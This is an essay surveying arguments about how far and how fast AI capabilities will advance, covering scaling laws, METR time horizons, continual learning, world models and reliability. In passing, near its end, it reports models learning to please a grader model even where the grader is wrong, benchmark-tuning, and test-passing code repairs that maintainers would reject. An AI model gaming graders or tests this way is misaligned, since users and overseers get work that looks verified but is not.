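The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues reached a much broader conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method and sample examples of what people do in different situations. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and it need only do slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and her colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows explosively as the situations get more complex.

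Their proof starts from a known hard problem in computer science. Given some data, a learner must decide whether a short program could predict them perfectly or whether no reasonably small program could do noticeably better than a coin toss. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for building a program from data, she could solve this problem by running the method and testing the program's predictions. But a fast solution to this problem would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems, which nearly all experts believe is impossible. If they are right, she has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" at best.

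Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on data from any source, including one designed to conceal its pattern, but she only has to learn from human behaviour, a single, highly structured source. Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" exactly and taking into account that a given learning system finds some patterns more readily than others.

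This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with just three nodes is intractable in the general case. Engineers can now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers because they don't need a method that works on every possible dataset. Human behaviour might still be too hard to learn for some other reason, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that it is.

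### Learning after training ends

Steven Byrnes bases his case for a ceiling on continual learning, which people can do and finished language models cannot. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) defines it as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. A person who spends 20 years in a profession comes to think differently, but a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed once it is in use. If you explain something to it today, the explanation won't carry over to the next conversation unless the software around the model has saved a note.

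Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitating people cannot give a model the ability to keep learning. He imagines a program that learns the game Breakout, starting with random play and changing its own weights over a million rounds. An engineer then trains a network similar to a language model to predict the program's moves, and freezes its weights. To imitate the program's improvement, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effects of a million weight changes in a different network without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would know after a million steps is to run it. In his view, a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning that happened in between.

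Byrnes uses a thought experiment to answer the usual reply that a model can learn from whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. He imagines training a model on text with no linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve tricky new problems or develop the subject further. Each time it produces a token, information passes through a fixed number of layers and never from a later layer back to an earlier one. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, and he thinks there are too few layers to build up all these concepts from scratch each time. A human student would also find the textbooks unintelligible at first, but her brain would change as she worked through them.

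A commenter replied that the model can work over several passes, writing down what it has worked out so that the early layers can build on it in the next pass. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could reward models for writing explanations that suit them. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought that later ones might pass, and that automating AI research might not require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

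Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes made his prediction, so it remains untested. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar video games, helped by its own notes, shows that a model with fixed weights can learn something substantial on the spot. But those games have a handful of rules, while linear algebra has many concepts that depend on each other. Byrnes's post is about what imitation can teach, and in it he leaves open whether engineers could add a separate learning process. He says explicitly that the post doesn't show that language models are dumb or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

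Engineers are trying to build models that learn continually. The main obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two workarounds: mixing old material with the new, and adding small trainable layers to a frozen model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write useful notes and consult them at the right times, with a penalty for length so that the notes fit in the context window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that ways of storing new knowledge in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Byrnes would not count a system of notes as real continual learning, however well it worked, but an assistant that reliably looks up last week's instructions may be good enough for some jobs.

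### Sutton's experience and LeCun's world models

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks large language models are limited because they learn by imitation. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods with plenty of computing power beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Enthusiasts for large language models often quote it, but Sutton does not share their enthusiasm. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen. If a model has no goal in the world, no outcome can show that its choice was a bad one.

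That is a good description of pretraining. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does give a model a goal and consequences, so part of Sutton's complaint is out of date. The rest still applies, because most of what people do in life can't be checked automatically, and the model usually stops learning after training. Sutton's former student David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, is pursuing a purer form of reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence without imitating human data. His precedent is AlphaZero, which outplayed the leading chess program after learning only from games against itself. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, which a company trying to learn medicine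 this way will not have.

LeCun wants machines to learn mainly by watching and acting. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he granted that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form but said they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. His opponent, Brown, replied that the models solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that he saw no sign of their progress levelling off. LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA model converts video into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, and predicts the next summary instead of every pixel. A robot could use these predictions to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

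The results are promising but modest. Meta reported that a robot using its V-JEPA 2 model succeeded 65 to 80 percent of the time when told to pick up objects it had not seen before and put them down in new places. LeCun has since left Meta and started AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion without any plans for revenue. Other companies build world models that generate video. Google's Genie 3 produces scenes that a user can explore, but they last only a few minutes and allow few actions. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They also need vast amounts of first-person video, which is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

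None of this shows that language models have a ceiling. A robot's success with a cup is evidence that JEPA works, but it isn't evidence that text prediction fails. So far, no rival method has matched language models at writing programs or proving theorems.

### If a new method is needed

Suppose that LeCun or Byrnes is right, and language models can't become AGI. Many people conclude that AGI must be far away. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that this doesn't follow, because a new method may not take long to arrive. The transformer, the network design that language models use, dates from 2017, nine years before he wrote. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years before. With no better information, he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time has an even chance of lasting as long again. In its simplest form, the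 rule says

P(no successor for another t years) = a / (a + t)

where a is the age of the present method. The chance that a successor has arrived reaches 25 percent when t is a/3, which is three years for an advance as big as the transformer and a little over five for one as big as deep learning. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to succeed by themselves often give similar dates. He also thinks the new method would catch on quickly, because the computers to run it already exist.

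The calculation is only as good as the choice of a. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer network, from 1967. If the missing idea is as fundamental as that one, the same rule gives 25 percent after about 20 years. Alexander points out that far more people now work on AI, but the rule doesn't account for the size of the workforce. Still, his calculation refutes anyone who moves directly from "it needs a new paradigm" to "it won't happen in my lifetime".

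His other argument is that companies have little incentive to risk money on unproven methods while bigger language models keep getting better. If those models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would resume at its old pace. Companies would probably search hard, but it is much less clear that they would find something within months. Money and talent have not always produced ideas on schedule, and LeCun has pursued his own for years.

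Language models might also help with the search. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that a scaled-up model might invent a way to learn continually even if it couldn't learn that way itself, though he doubts this will happen soon. Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, saw about a 50 percent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

Byrnes is surer than either that something is missing, but he does not find this reassuring. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human brain shows there is a fairly simple, undiscovered core of intelligence, and that language model researchers underestimate what a machine built around it could do. If he is right, a ceiling on language models could mean less warning before something much more capable appears.

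## Extending the curve: exponential or S-shaped progress

Forecasters who expect much more from language models usually extrapolate from the models' past progress. An old objection is that a trend can rise steadily without leading to the goal. In the 1960s the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress in their field as movement towards its ultimate goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon, even though no amount of climbing would get him there.

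Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". A program does something impressive in a restricted setting, and its makers describe it as the first step in continuous progress towards general intelligence. He thought such efforts had repeatedly failed for lack of common sense, which people use all the time but programmers could not write down as facts and rules. Melanie Mitchell restated the objection in her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think". She argued that success at a narrow task need not be a step towards general intelligence, although people had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz-show winner Watson and GPT-3 that way.

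The objection is right that past progress doesn't guarantee general intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models can't lead there. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas one language model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, so it is harder to call its success narrow. Language models have also learned much common sense from text. This supports Dreyfus's view that hand-written rules were the wrong method, but it also means that the obstacle he pointed to did not stop progress. Anyone who expects another obstacle should say what it is, and anyone who extends a trend should explain why the thing it measures bears on general intelligence.

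### What scaling laws predict

The most regular trend in AI is the fall in prediction error, the average penalty a model pays for each token it fails to foresee. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this error follows a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a fitted constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Some of the reported trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

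Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed formula in 2022, fitted to more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The two fractions shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The 1.69 stays, because even a perfect predictor could not know exactly what somebody will write next. Other researchers have since disputed the constants, but the general shape has held up well. The table gives the formula's predictions, with each row needing about 100 times as much computing power as the one above it:

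| Adjustable numbers | Training tokens | Prediction error | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 17% |

The last hundredfold increase lowers the error by only 0.06, but this need not discourage anyone who expects great things from scale. The error is an average over all tokens, and a few of them matter much more than the rest. Suppose a worked solution to a mathematics problem is 1,000 tokens long and one token gives the final answer. If a model raises its probability for that token from 1 percent to 90 percent, it goes from nearly always wrong to usually right, yet its average penalty over the whole text falls by just 0.0045. A fall of 0.06 could therefore reflect large gains in skill or only slightly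 better guesses about which adjective comes next, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

It also describes only pretraining, so it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. Developers still find it a useful measure of the base model. Late in 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others use it to follow progress, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. (Perplexity is e^L, so it carries the same information as the error.)

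### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Some skills seem to improve abruptly as models grow, even though error falls smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected such cases, calling an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply once the model reached 13 billion adjustable numbers. When scores stay flat as models grow, forecasters therefore can't safely infer that a skill will never arrive, nor can they say when it will.

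Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. Many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each one right independently:

| Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right column seems to show an ability appearing suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens it got wrong, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score.

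This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A sum with nine digits right out of ten is still wrong, so an accountant who uses the model will notice a sudden change from useless to useful. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on several tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

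OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's prediction error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. This suggests that forecasters can sometimes predict a particular skill if they have already found a measure on which small models make partial progress, but they can't get that measure from a scaling law.

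### How METR calculates a time horizon

Ordinary test scores are a poor way to tell whether progress is exponential. A percentage can't go above 100, so the scores of every successful series of models eventually level off. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR proposed a measure with no upper limit, the time horizon.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first times people on its tasks. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and gives them the same instructions as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For the 29 percent of tasks without usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each agent then attempts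 each task about six times, and a program marks the results.

The next step is to fit a curve for each agent:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so in this formula every doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

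Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, has a horizon of 59 minutes for 50 percent success and 15 minutes for 80 percent. These figures imply a β of about 0.7, which means that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The model would succeed at about half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, so an exponential trend appears as a straight line. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have quickened in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that it did, from about threefold growth a year to about tenfold, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

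A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works, which is usually much less. The agent's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be very different. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them separately.

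### A test with too few hard tasks

The estimates below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which The Decoder reported in May 2026:

| System | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
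| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The intervals are so wide because locating the 50 percent point requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but said that the newest models still failed relatively few. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR's chart now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With so few long tasks, the choice of statistical method also matters more. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by as much as 20 percent and changed older ones less.

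*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted in April that the test could not show a significant difference between Mythos and Opus 4.6, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The post also cites evidence that the models' abilities extend beyond the test. In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics programs on its own, a task Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks.

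In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), performance on automatically checkable tasks is still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

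Gary Marcus thinks people exaggerate the shortage of hard tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the test runs out of them only if success half the time is good enough. At 80 or 95 percent, the present tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. He is right that a 50 percent horizon doesn't measure reliability, but METR finds that the 80 percent horizons, though shorter, have grown at a very similar rate. Marcus also thinks that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from bigger models. If so, the chart records the progress of whole systems and is not evidence for scaling alone.

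Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are artificial and that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical professionals would, every horizon should be half as long. That would set the line back by one doubling, or a few months of progress, without changing its slope. To create a false exponential, the bias would have to grow with the length of the task. This is possible, since long tasks are the hardest to time, but Witkin would need to show it. The artificial tasks are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to extend the line to ordinary employment. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' internal data contradict that extension.

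### An S-curve through the same points

Every exponential trend in the physical world stops eventually, so the practical question is when. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's trend might already be slowing. They fitted METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. Their fit put the turning point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025.

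They also offered a reason for a slowdown. On their account, a model's horizon is the product of two things, the quality of the base model and the boost from training it to reason, and each follows its own sigmoid:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

When they fitted this to the data, the base model's turning point fell in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning's fell in June 2026. They suggested that scaling up base models had become too expensive to keep the trend going, and that reasoning had taken over just in time.

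In this account, the components are multiplied together, so their growth rates add up. Each component grows exponentially while it is far below its turning point, and its contribution to the total rate falls to zero as it matures. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with evenly spaced turning points, that the product grows exponentially at first, then at a declining percentage rate, and levels off after the last turning point. If they are right, someone who extends METR's straight line is assuming that researchers will keep finding new components.

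That is a useful way to think about the trend, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Ge and colleagues compared curves by their mean squared error, measured in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Product of two sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 |

METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for early and late models. When errors are squared in raw minutes, the late models dominate. If a curve gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of five minutes instead of 30 seconds, it is wrong by a factor of ten, and its squared error is about 20. If it gives GPT-5 two hours instead of the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR estimated with its original tasks, it is wrong by 12 percent, and its squared error is 289. The single sigmoid's score therefore mostly reflects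 how closely it follows the last few models, and METR's curve does badly on a measure it was not fitted to minimise.

Ge and colleagues also judged the curves on the same 15 points they had used to fit them. The single sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, and it can match an exponential arbitrarily closely if its ceiling is high enough. A sigmoid fitted to the same data by the same rule will therefore never do noticeably worse, even if the true trend is exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They say that they wanted to show a plateau was plausible, and that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

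METR had its own reason for not fitting a sigmoid, which is that the early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. The table shows three invented trends that all start at one hour:

| Time elapsed, in initial doubling times | Sigmoid, ceiling 100 hours | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 hours | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

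After three doublings, the exponential and S-shaped trends differ by a few percent, far less than the uncertainty in any of METR's recent estimates. After ten, they differ by a factor of 11. A small error in the early data can therefore change the fitted ceiling enormously. This equally weakens the claim that METR's data rule out a ceiling.

### What later models did

Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that all exponentials end, but objects to people assuming that this one is ending just as they look at it. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates in various countries would soon level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about solar power's growth year after year. He puts Ge and colleagues first in his list of examples because the next model released was far above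 their curve.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The fitted curve turned in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours, so it implied a ceiling of about four hours. Five days before the date on the preprint, METR had published a figure of about six hours for GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from METR's new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours. But even the lower end of the interval for Mythos, 8.5 hours, is about twice the implied ceiling.

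The product of two sigmoids did no better. It stayed close to METR's seven-month line until July 2026, then flattened. Extending that line from GPT-5 gives a little under seven hours by July, but METR had already measured Mythos at 16 hours or more in March, so the original exponential was also too low. Neither an exponential nor an S-curve fitted to the data up to 2025 would have predicted this. The broader idea that the trend depends on a succession of new components could still be right, because reasoning may have had more room to improve than 15 data points could show, or another component may have added to it.

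Alexander's list is a selection of famous mistakes, but he also includes a counterexample. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Anyone who had extended the long-run trend would have been badly wrong. He says a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this, since they would have known the limits of the last type of engine and that no government wanted to pay for a better one. His explanation sounds right, though it is easier to give in hindsight.

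### How long an unexplained trend should last

If nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb he also applied to the arrival of new AI methods. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, seven years before he wrote. If the trend ended within two more years, it would have lasted less than nine years in total, and we would now be in the last two-ninths of it. The chance of that is 2/9, or about 22 percent, if we are equally likely to be at any point in the trend's life. The median forecast is that the trend lasts another seven years.

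The answer depends heavily on when we start counting. Alexander says we should count from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's trend last did so in 2024, when it sped up, so it is about two years old and has a 50 percent chance of changing again within the next two years. That change could be another speedup rather than a slowdown.

The rule also assumes that we are looking at a random moment, but people argue about trends when they have become spectacular, which may be more likely near the end. There is no obvious way to correct for this, and Alexander offers the calculation only as a default for people who reject every detailed model of AI progress. He seems right that "it must level off some time" is no substitute for the calculation or a detailed model.

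How fast horizons grow matters as much as whether their growth slows. If they start at 16 hours and double every seven months, they will reach about 170 hours in two years, or a month of full-time work. If they double every four months, they will reach about 1,000 hours in that time, or half a year of full-time work.

For that reason, explanations of the recent speed are more useful than another fitted curve. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, on which companies had been spending a small but rapidly growing share of their computing power. A company can raise that share from 1 percent to 50 percent only once, so the post expects growth to return to a slower pace, without a plateau, in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the total. Somebody could check this explanation by measuring that share. AI systems that speed up AI research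 could instead make growth faster.

### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that going from three minutes to 30 is as much progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's formula has this assumption built in, because it makes a task's difficulty rise linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems.

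Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all systems, that could bend to fit the data. They also allowed for the fact that some tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest, and that related tasks tend to be hard or easy together. The curve came out close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that a typical half-hour task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a typical two-minute one. To check that they weren't just fitting noise, they used their models to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The new models did better than the best version of METR's method on all 12 measures they tried.

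On this evidence, the systems of the GPT-4 period, whose horizons lay between two and 15 minutes, improved less than the chart suggests, because a small gain in ability was enough to carry a system across the flat stretch. For some of these systems, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The estimates for the latest systems barely change, because their horizons lie far beyond the flat stretch.

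Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, which they describe as an empirical fact. Their calculations do not use release dates. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, suitably rescaled, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996). METR may therefore have measured ability quite accurately, while the chart's labels in minutes are less exact than they look.

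They measure ability in log-odds, so a steady exponential rise in time horizons becomes a straight line. With the slope calculated above for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, if horizons double every seven months, the odds of success on any given task also double every seven months. A task that the best model completes 10 percent of the time would reach 18 percent after seven months, 31 percent after 14 and 47 percent after 21. This is the same trend as "exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do", but it sounds much less explosive. Neither description is more correct, but someone who wants to know when AI could take over a month-long project needs the one based on task length.

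The conversion has to hold for long tasks to serve that purpose, and METR's set of 228 tasks stops at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight after that. Perhaps a system that can do a week's work already has most of what it needs to do a month's, as seems to have been true of two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Time horizons would then rise sharply while ability improved at its usual rate. Or perhaps projects lasting several weeks require new skills, such as remembering why somebody made a decision two weeks earlier. Horizons would then level off, and the chart would look like a sigmoid even though the systems were improving as fast as before.

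## From measured tasks to ordinary work and to superintelligence

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and, usually, a program that marks the result. Forecasters still use such tests to predict when AI will do ordinary work, and some also predict that once AI can do its developers' work, it will improve itself into superintelligence. Evidence against one prediction may not count against the other. For example, AI could transform research at a few companies while most hospitals and law firms change slowly.

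### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against the first prediction. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people then reorganise their work around the products, with these stages moving at different speeds. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods.

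Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came roughly 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do under good conditions, from reliability, whether it does so every time. GPT-4 scored high on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Their more worrying example is software that the American medical records company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in development, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Researchers found that it missed two-thirds of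 sepsis cases in one hospital system.

Unreliable help can be worth less than nothing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a task takes a professional 60 minutes, that explaining it to an agent takes five, and that she redoes the work herself whenever the agent gets it wrong:

| Agent's success rate | Time to check the result | Average time in total |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 minutes | 38 minutes |
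| 70% | 45 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 95% | 45 minutes | 53 minutes |

In the second row, she would have been quicker without the agent. Even at a 95 percent success rate, slow checking takes up nearly all the time the agent saves. The first and second rows would look the same on a benchmark that reports only the success rate.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The evidence on adoption is mixed. Hundreds of millions of people adopted chatbots within three years, much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but many used them lightly. In August 2025 Sam Altman disclosed that before GPT-5 began choosing a reasoning model for them, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users had been using one on a given day.

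Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect rapid change. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI soon taking over its own development. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, which would not be normal. So the claim that AI is a normal technology is not by itself an argument that strong AGI is far off. The claim also applies least to AI companies, where the people who build a new tool can start using it the same day.

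### Work that a machine can check

The way models are trained gives a more specific reason to doubt that progress on tests will carry over to ordinary jobs. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs a huge number of quick, cheap and mostly correct verdicts on a model's attempts. A computer can run a program against its tests in seconds, but it can't determine that quickly whether a company's new strategy was wise.

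This does not divide the professions neatly into safe and threatened ones, because nearly every job contains both kinds of work:

| Field | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether a client should settle |
| Medicine | Whether a reading of a scan matches a later biopsy | Whether a frail patient is better off without surgery |
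| Management | Whether the accounts balance | Whether a reorganisation was a good idea |

Hard cases may take years to judge, and the verdict depends partly on what other people did in the meantime. Nobody can rerun the same year with the other decision. If training needs quick verdicts, models should improve quickly at the work in the middle column and slowly at the work in the right column. A lawyer might then hand much of her research to a model, while her judgment became a larger share of what clients pay for.

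Progress in 2025 broadly fitted this. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had advanced most in domains where answers are easy to verify. They added that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real use.

Even in programming, automatic tests check only part of what people want. SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark in which agents repair faults in real open-source projects, and automatic tests decide whether each repair works. According to METR's *Notes*, a study published in March 2026 found that the people who maintain those projects would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed. Working code can still be hard to read or break the project's conventions, and training on the tests alone doesn't reward a model for avoiding these problems.

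But models have also improved at work that no program can grade. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a sales forecast. Experts compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from about 10 to 35 percent in a year, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. By December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71 percent of comparisons.

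This is evidence against a strict version of the checkability argument. Skills that models learn from mathematics and code may be useful elsewhere, and developers can also have a second model grade answers against criteria written by experts. A model trained that way learns to give answers the grader scores highly, even where the grader is wrong. However, GDPval's tasks supplied all the necessary context in the prompt. Models seemed to do less well in occupations that involve building relationships over time or working out what a client wants, so a strong result on GDPval does not imply that a model could do the whole job.

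OpenAI's records of its own research fit the theory poorly in another way. In the company's November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, even though a computer can run and time such code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The coding and infrastructure tasks may be harder because an agent has to know more about the company's existing software. Checkability therefore seems a better guide to where training can improve a model quickly than to where the model already does well.

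### Trials with programmers

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial on whether AI saved programmers time. It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

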